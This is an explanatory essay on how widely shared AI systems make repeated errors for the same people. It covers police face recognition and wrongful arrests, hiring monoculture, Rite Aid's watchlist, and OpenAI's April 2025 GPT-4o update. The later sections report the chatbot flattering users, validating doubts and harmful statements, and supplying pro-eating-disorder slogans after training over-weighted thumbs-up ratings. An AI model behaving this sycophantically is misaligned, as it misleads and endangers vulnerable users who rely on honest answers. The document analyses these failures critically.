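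The inspectors also found officers uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which makes reliable matches less likely. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. According to CaraComp, police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Mistakes in unlogged searches also can't be counted.

The inspectorate's findings matched an earlier warning from the data protection regulator. Its audits had found that police followed the rules less well for retrospective searches than for live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The regulator asked for better training and records, and for checks that the systems were accurate and that forces were reducing the risk of bias.

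In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had matched him with a man on security footage. Choudhury has a beard, and the man had no facial hair. Choudhury also thought the man looked about ten years younger. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers held him for almost ten hours. His photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

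Thames Valley Police defended the arrest as based on officers' own visual assessment. If so, officers applied the safeguard as designed and it still failed. The force admitted to Choudhury that bias in the software might have contributed, but an officer saw no need to raise the case for wider learning because a review was already under way.

Human checks are weaker than they sound because they are not independent of the software. The software has searched 19 million photographs for the ones most like the person in the footage, so even an innocent candidate is likely to look similar, whereas an officer would reject a randomly chosen photograph at once. The officer also knows that a computer suggested the match.

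If operators rejected 95% of false candidates from every group, a gap would remain. In 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database, the 990 false results for Black women at a threshold of 0.80 would fall to about 50, and the 10 for white women to fewer than one. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the ratio would be the same. To close the gap, operators would have to be better at rejecting false candidates from the groups for which the software returns the most. The National Physical Laboratory did not test the operators, but it could do so in a similar experiment by giving them candidate lists that contain only wrong people and measuring how often they accept one from each group.

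Similar arrests have happened in the United States. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after software matched a grainy security image with his old driving licence photograph. They held him for about 30 hours. The city paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone.

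Most of the people in the known American cases are Black, but some are white. Harvey Murphy was arrested in Texas in 2023 over an armed robbery at a Houston sunglasses shop, although he said he had been in California at the time. He sued, blaming a face search that the companies involved, rather than the police, had run. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid also used such software on its customers. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in North Dakota, until bank records showed she had been at home.

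Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have resulted from face searches. The Washington Post had found at least eight in the United States by January 2025, but a suspect may never learn that a face search led to the arrest, especially if the case ends in a plea bargain. UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025, but this is weak evidence that there were none. Some forces weren't logging their searches, and Choudhury learned why police had suspected him only after he complained. The figure also leaves out people whom police questioned but didn't arrest.

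The known cases therefore can't be used to calculate a rate for each group. Most involve Black people, which is consistent with the test results but would also be likely if police searched for Black suspects more often or if Black people were overrepresented in the databases. The cases involving white people show that a low false positive rate for a group does not protect its members from careless investigations.

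Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police use of face recognition is too dangerous whether or not the software is accurate. That position would hold even if every performance gap disappeared. The narrower case for better software is that fewer false candidates would give careless officers fewer chances to arrest the wrong person.

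### Newer software and smaller gaps

NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms for a report published in December 2019. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, many gave 10 to 100 times as many false positives for some groups as for others. False positive rates tended to be higher for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, and higher for women than for men. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data strongly affects the gap.

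But NIST also found that some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Face recognition companies and their supporters stress this result, arguing that critics judge the whole industry by its weaker or older products. Cognitec's record partly supports this argument. In NIST's tests, the company's false match rate for its worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 version of its algorithm to 0.5% for one submitted in 2024, according to Biometric Update.

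According to a Federation of American Scientists article cited by CaraComp, even the system that ranked first in March 2025 had very uneven false positive rates. Its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50 was the lower one, and its rate for West African women older than 65 was 358 times as high. This comparison combines extremes of age, sex and ancestry, and a ratio that large can arise when both rates are tiny. For police, the number of false matches at the threshold they use is more informative than the ratio. Even a tiny error rate per comparison can produce many false matches when every search involves 19 million comparisons.

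The Home Office has bought software from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's, and that software's test results are the strongest evidence for the industry's argument. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale. For every group, at any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software found every person who was in the database (a TPIR of 100%) and returned no one when the person was not (an FPIR of 0%).

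On these photographs, police would no longer have to choose between false matches and misses, as they did with the older software. Police chiefs faced that choice in 2024 partly because they were using a 2020 product.

Differences between groups reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside this range. When it lowered the threshold to 2010, the overall false positive identification rate was 5%. The rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41, but the laboratory reported no significant difference by ethnicity or gender. When it raised the threshold to 7727, the overall true positive identification rate fell to 95%, and the software correctly identified 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women.

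Police may not be able to stay within the good range of thresholds. That range exists because, in clear photographs, the lowest score for a true match was higher than the highest score for a false one. Blurred pictures would lower some of the true scores, and a database 100 times larger would probably contain some closer lookalikes. If the two sets of scores overlapped, police would again have to choose between missing true matches and accepting false ones, and forces that wanted more leads would have the same reason to lower the threshold. The Home Office claims that the software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but this does not commit anyone to using those settings.

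The replacement software has been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it in operation early in 2026. In February, Hanson (2026) still described the test as a future step in *Biometrics*, another ministerial answer to Parliament. When asked in March when forces would get the software, Jones (2026) referred to the coming inspection in a second answer titled *Police*. The inspectorate reported in November that the algorithm was still more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, so forces were probably still using the old software during the inspection. The report came more than two and a half years after the Home Office received the draft findings.

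The laboratory's tests have found fewer problems with live systems. In 2023, the laboratory tested software from the Japanese company NEC for the London and South Wales forces. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that retrospective searches showed no variation between groups and that, at some settings for live use, the differences were not statistically significant. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live systems, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

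Low error rates for live systems depend heavily on whether police count errors per face scanned or per alert. Bot Mutiny reports that in a five-month trial in Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. That is one incorrect alert for about every 153,000 faces. But if the only correct alerts were those that led to the 122 arrests, about 7% of alerts were wrong. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the error rate per alert. A civil liberties group disputed how police calculated the error rate. Neither figure is broken down by group.

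In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) tested another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at the police's request. It used the same method and dataset as for NEC's software, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. The photographs of volunteers that the Metropolitan Police collected in 2022 have now been used to test four companies' products.

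Reusing the dataset makes the products easier to compare, but it also repeats its omissions. Only 24 of the 401 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity, and the retrospective tests left them out of the comparison between ethnic groups. Those tests also didn't include the blurred stills that inspectors found officers uploading. The laboratory could blur copies of the photographs it already has and run the searches again, which would show whether Idemia's good range holds for the pictures that police use.

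## How wide deployment repeats the same errors on the same people

UK police forces share the software that searches the Police National Database, so someone it wrongly picks out in a search from one city can be wrongly picked out again in a search from another. Companies share systems too, because buying one is usually cheaper than building one. Wide use of one system increases the number of errors and can make them fall repeatedly on the same people. If those people then stop using the system, the developer has less data to improve it.

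### How a small error rate adds up

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites an estimate that 131 million Americans use face recognition every day, for example to unlock a phone. It puts the error rate in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions. If each person used face recognition once a day at that rate, there would be 131,000 errors a day, though this is only an illustration because NIST's tests don't measure everyday phone use.

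If the errors were spread evenly, each person would encounter one every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If they all fell on 1% of users, each of those 1.3 million people would encounter one every ten days and everyone else would encounter none. Overall accuracy would be 99.9% in both cases.

A thousand small systems with the same error rate and total use would make as many errors as one large system. Volume does more harm when cheap software lets an organisation check people it would otherwise have left alone. Suppose a chain of shops scans a million customers, 100 of whom are on its watchlist. The software catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Staff receive about 1,090 alerts, 92% of them for the wrong person.

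### One model, five employers

Suppose five employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is 1 in 10. For 100,000 suitable applicants, the expected results are:

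| Wrongly rejected by | Independent errors | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| No employer | 59,049 people | 90,000 people |
| One to four employers | 40,950 people | 0 people |
| All five employers | 1 person | 10,000 people |
| Total wrong rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Sharing the model doesn't increase the total number of errors, and it spares many applicants a wrong rejection, but 10,000 people now have nowhere left to apply. No employer would notice the change, because each still wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants.

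Sharing a model also widens the absolute gap between groups in how many people are shut out. If the error rate for another group is 20%, independent employers would shut out 32 of its members in every 100,000, compared with 1 in the better-served group. With a shared model, the figures would be 20,000 and 10,000.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that critics exaggerate the dangers. Examples like the one above assume that each employer accepts everyone who passes a test. If the number of jobs is fixed, an employer whose favourite has gone elsewhere hires the next person on the list. With three candidates and two jobs, one person is left out whether or not the employers share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three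 chance of being left out either way.

The argument holds for the number of people unemployed at any one time. But if a shared system ranks the same person last whenever she applies, she could be out of work for years, while separate systems might spread shorter spells of unemployment among several people. The argument also depends on jobs being scarce, so it doesn't apply to speech recognition, where garbling one person's words doesn't give anyone else a better transcript.

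Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that every member of some group goes without a job. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that no member is hired when there are too few jobs to reach them, while a mixture might let some members get jobs. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one guarantees that at least one member is hired, while a mixture could exclude them all by coincidence. Most performance gaps fall short of total exclusion, though, and a group can suffer badly even if a few of its members get jobs.

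### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Employers can also lose from sharing an algorithm. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which goes first. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor. The staffs' mistakes are independent, but the vendor sells both firms the same list.

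If both firms buy the list, the one that hires second has to take the list's second choice. If it used its own ranking instead, it could take its own first choice unless the other firm had already hired that person. That first choice can be better than the list's second choice, even if the list is more accurate overall.

Let $U_A$ be the average quality of the first firm's hire if it uses the algorithm, and $U_H$ if it uses human staff. Let $U_{AH}$ be the quality of the second firm's hire when the first firm used the algorithm and the second used staff, and define $U_{AA}$ and $U_{HH}$ in the same way. Now choose an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with either method. Then

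$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH}$$

The left side is the total quality of both hires when both firms use the algorithm, and the right side is the total when both use staff. The inequality holds because a less accurate rival tends to leave better candidates behind. If the algorithm becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm does better by buying it whatever the other does, yet their combined hires are still worse than if both had used their own staff.

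This result depends on the algorithm being only modestly better than the staff, since a perfect list would give the two firms the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there. Both results measure total welfare rather than effects on particular groups, and a market can do well on that measure while repeatedly rejecting the same people.

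### What happened to 3.4 million applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real applicants from one employer to another. Its data came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

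For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, based on how they played the games. Pymetrics stored applicants' results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications. The researchers counted these as rejections because a typical position had about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to read the ones at the bottom.

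Of the almost 36,000 people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected from all of them. If every position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation, though that 4% is only about 21 people. Bommasani and colleagues did a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

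The study had no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so it can't show how many rejections were mistakes. Even employers with separate methods would tend to reject the same weak candidates. For comparison, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. The résumés in that experiment were designed to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would make separate employers agree. Rejections closely followed the pattern expected by chance, but because of that design, the comparison can't show how much of the repetition in the study came from sharing a vendor.

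The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so the models never all rejected the same person. Since nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also considered only jobs that were linked, through other people's applications, to the ones each person had actually applied for. Among those jobs, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

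Most of the applicants (84%) used pymetrics for only one application, which limits how much repetition this vendor could have caused. Some of them may have encountered similar software from other vendors.

### Different language models, similar mistakes

Employers that rank résumés with different language models may still reject the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none.

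Some of that 20% may have been weak candidates whom any sensible employer would turn down. But the simulation shows that counting vendors can be misleading, because applicants rejected by one company's model are more likely to be rejected by another's.

Shared training data may be one cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on the same data more often failed the same people. Starting from the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. This pattern of repeated failure was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Disaggregated evaluation could therefore miss many of the people whom several systems fail, because those people may share no recorded attribute.

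Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found similar repetition among models already in use in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, and improving the models mostly did not reduce it. Some cases are hard for humans too, and dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted the pattern of results across the models but did not fully explain it.

### When badly served users leave

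A job applicant can't easily avoid an employer's screening software, but someone whose phone misunderstands her can stop dictating to it. The developer then has fewer recordings of people who speak as she does when it trains the next version. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this feedback with a simple equation for the number of users in each group:

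$$\text{users next round} = \text{users now} \times \text{share who stay} + \text{new users}$$

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate rises. The number of new users stays the same, however bad the product's reputation becomes. After each round, the developer retrains the system to minimise the average error over its current users.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups start using a system in every round, and the share of each group that leaves per round equals the system's error rate for that group. If the error rate is 5% for group A and 20% for group B, group A settles at 20,000 users and group B at 5,000. Group B makes up half of the new users but only a fifth of the training data. If retraining on that data lowers group A's error rate to 4% and raises group B's to 25%, the groups move towards 25,000 and 4,000 users, and group B's share falls to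 14%.

Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the groups start with equal numbers and similar error rates. In one simulation, random fluctuations gave one group slightly more users, and retraining favoured that group. After 500 rounds, the other group had almost disappeared from the data. The spiral starts only if improving the system for one group makes it sufficiently worse for the other, and how much worse it must get depends on how readily users leave. The spiral would not start if the model could learn both groups' speech without getting worse at either.

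The researchers also tested a training method that gives extra weight to the users with the largest errors and doesn't require data on which group each user belongs to. They built autocomplete systems from tweets in African American English and standard American English. They then asked 1,000 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to retype ten tweets each and say whether they would keep using the system. From the answers, they estimated that about 70% of the African American English group would keep using a system trained the ordinary way, compared with about 85% for one trained with the new method.

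The researchers simulated how the user base would change over time because a live experiment would have cost too much. Participants only said whether they would leave, which is different from leaving. They also typed in an assigned dialect, which may not have been their own. Hashimoto and colleagues cite reports of feedback loops in predictive policing and credit markets, but people can't opt out of police patrols the way they can stop using an app, so those loops are weak evidence that users leave in this way.

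In the pymetrics case, feedback could occur without anyone choosing to leave, because the company trained its models on clients' current employees. If a model rejects most applicants from a group, few of them become employees, and the next model has few examples of successful employees from that group. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of its US stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Most of the stores with face recognition were in or near big cities such as New York, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, according to the FTC's complaint (2023).

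Staff uploaded pictures of suspects to a shared watchlist, and the company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The list grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were of poor quality, including stills from security cameras and photographs taken on employees' phones. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave. If the person refused, employees were to call the police.

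According to the FTC, one picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, within five days. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another in May 2020. Over the next several months it produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period, and about 99% of its alerts came from the Los Angeles area. One bad entry in a shared database could thus bring suspicion on people across the country, and anyone who resembled the picture could set off alerts in many stores.

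The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid already knew about false positives when it hired a second vendor, but again did not ask for test results. It also did not track how many alerts were wrong. Employees who trusted the alerts followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families, or made them leave without their medicine.

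Rite Aid's face recognition system was more likely to produce false positives in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were, according to the FTC. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas, according to a passage of the complaint quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. These figures imply that a store in one of those other areas was about six times as likely to have the system. Even software that was equally accurate for every group would have produced more false alerts for the people who lived there.

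According to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, Rite Aid called the system a pilot in a limited number of stores and said it had stopped using it before the FTC's investigation began. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and any models derived from them.

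If Rite Aid uses another biometric system, it must test the system before launch and at least once a year, in conditions like those in its stores. The tests must check whether error rates differ by race, sex, age, disability and other attributes, alone or in combination. The company must also review its watchlist every month and remove any picture that has led to two or more false matches. It cannot use the system without sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate.

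A rushed launch can't explain eight years without adequate testing. According to Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, the complaint describes a company presentation that listed "media attention and customer acceptance" as the only risk of expanding the programme. The company apparently considered how customers would react to the technology, but not how often it would lead to false accusations.

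### Is one large system easier to check and repair?

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture could make discrimination easier to find and remove, because outcomes can be traced to one algorithm. With many algorithms, outcomes depend on how the separate rankings interact and which firm hires first. An auditor with time to examine only one system would also cover far more people by choosing one that 156 employers use over one that a single employer built.

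The pymetrics study partly supports this. The researchers could follow the same applicants between employers, and see how they would have done elsewhere, because one vendor held the records and the models. This would have been hard if each employer had built its own system.

But a central audit of the same data can miss the problem. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, which is above the 80% threshold that US employment guidelines use as a warning sign. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier combined positions this way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

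Bommasani and colleagues then looked at each position separately. At 10.6% of positions with enough data, Black applicants' success rate was below 80% of the most successful group's, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to these positions. Black women sent 44% of theirs to positions that failed the same test when they were compared with other groups defined by both race and gender. Results for different jobs had partly cancelled out in the average, just as results for different groups can.

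These gaps remained after the vendor's own checks and its attempts to remove bias from each model. An auditor would have had to examine hundreds of models because the vendor's customers did not all use the same system. The audit was possible only because pymetrics agreed to provide the data, and the researchers found no workable way to get the same data from other vendors.

Rite Aid's shared list made errors easier to find and fix than separate lists in 130 stores would have, but it also spread them further, since a bad picture on a separate list would have caused false alerts in only one store. Rite Aid did not look for the problem. Even a simple count of alerts per picture would have revealed one that set off 900 in five days, and deleting it from the shared list would have stopped those alerts in every store at once.

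Repair can also be slow after the vendor has done its part, as with the UK police's face search software. The order requiring group-by-group tests at Rite Aid came more than three years after the company had switched its system off.

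## Chatbots released quickly to very large numbers of users

Rite Aid's software did only one thing, so the company could have found its worst watchlist entries by counting alerts. People use a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for many different tasks, from getting help with a spreadsheet to asking whether a chest pain is serious. The developer can't list every use in advance, so no benchmark covers them all.

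Chatbot testers also have no fixed list of groups to check. A team testing face recognition can start with skin type, gender and age, but the people a chatbot serves worst may have nothing in common except that they are frightened, or that they believe something untrue about themselves and want someone to agree. Test data rarely includes labels for these states, and a person's state can change from week to week.

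The chatbot also keeps changing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the following year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That is about one every ten weeks. An evaluation that took six months to plan and run would describe a version that most people no longer used.

Each chatbot update can reach a huge number of people within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 1.2 billion by September 2026. If one in 1,000 users is going through a mental health crisis, that is now 1.2 million people.

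### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them even when it should not have. All users had the update by the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and published a longer explanation on May 2.

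The cause was how OpenAI trains its models. The company takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to sample requests, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users.

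The balance between these signals matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight $w$,

$$\text{reward} = (1 - w) \times \text{main signal} + w \times \text{user approval}$$

The honest reply gets the higher reward when $w$ is below one-third. If $w$ starts at zero, a change that raises it by 0.2 would look harmless, and so would a second such change if the team tested it alone. Together they would raise $w$ to 0.4, and training would favour flattery.

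OpenAI believes something similar happened with its update, which added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but by the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first, simpler explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply at the time, so it can miss harm from flattery that only appears weeks later.

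The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on most of the stored test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users, though some covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

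Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to catching the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

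A/B tests are poorly suited to catching harm to a small group. Suppose 100,000 people try an update, 100 of them are in crisis, and 80% of users approved of the old version. If approval falls to zero among the 100 and rises by two points among the others, overall approval still rises by about 1.9 points. Breaking the result down by group would reveal the drop, but only if the people in crisis disliked the new replies. Someone who wants a chatbot to confirm a dangerous belief may well press thumbs-up when it does. Approval would then rise among the people the update harmed, because approval doesn't measure harm.

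OpenAI lacked a test for the problem and trusted user ratings over its own experts. This explains the release better than deadline pressure, which neither of the company's accounts mentions. OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. A longer trial might have helped, since the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time. But the testers had warned OpenAI before the launch, and acting on that warning would have required only a delay.

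OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and publish known limitations with each update. It also planned to offer several default personalities, because a single one could not suit 500 million people from every culture. Neither account includes a commitment to measure results group by group.

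Central control made the repair fast. OpenAI reduced much of the problem on Sunday night by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and the full return to the old version took about 24 hours. By contrast, UK police forces waited years for replacement face search software. But OpenAI couldn't undo what people had already done on the chatbot's advice.

### Which users were most at risk

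Besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful statements. When a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT supplied slogans praising hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

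The people most at risk were therefore probably those for whom a chatbot's agreement is dangerous, such as people with delusions, eating disorders or thoughts of harming themselves or others. A programmer who is overpraised for mediocre code is harmed much less. People with no one else to ask for a second opinion may also have been at greater risk. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, which would affect regular users most, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

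This ranking is an inference from the kinds of replies people received, because OpenAI did not publish rates of harm for any group. The company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### Allegations of shortened testing

Reports that OpenAI rushed its safety tests concern the earlier, original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some safety staff had felt pressure to hurry to meet the company's launch date. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to the report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

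OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand and had agreed with company leaders to release an earlier version if the results were alarming. The team decided not to work this way again. But in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025).

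The 2024 tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI would have learned little about how GPT-4o answers a suicidal teenager from another month of those tests. Linking the compressed week of testing to harm to people in crisis would require evidence that the company also cut short its mental health tests or dropped some it would otherwise have run.

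That connection is in dispute in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Seven more lawsuits in November also alleged a rushed release with limited testing (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025).

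Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that Altman personally overruled the safety team and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week. It quotes an employee's remark about the launch party that had appeared in the Washington Post two years earlier, so the growing number of complaints does not necessarily mean there are more independent witnesses.

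OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It said in its court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

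No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI was at fault. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge combined 13 cases, including the Raines', into a coordinated proceeding in January 2026. In August, the judge in charge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, in a ruling about overlap with the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

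States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in any of these cases, the public may learn which tests it planned, which it ran, and how long each took.

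### What happens when people ask about symptoms

In 2026, OpenAI said it was developing new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which should catch problems that single questions miss. But these tests are useful only if real people behave like the simulated users, and a study of medical advice gives some reason to doubt that they do.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people selected to match the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers assigned some participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3). A control group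 could use any other method, and most used a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and the right action 56% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and the right action about 44% of the time. People using search engines identified the condition over 40% of the time. The chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing an action, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*.

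Much of the loss occurred during the conversation. Participants gave details a little at a time and often didn't know which ones mattered. The models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of suddenly having "the worst headache ever" and got advice to seek help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal.

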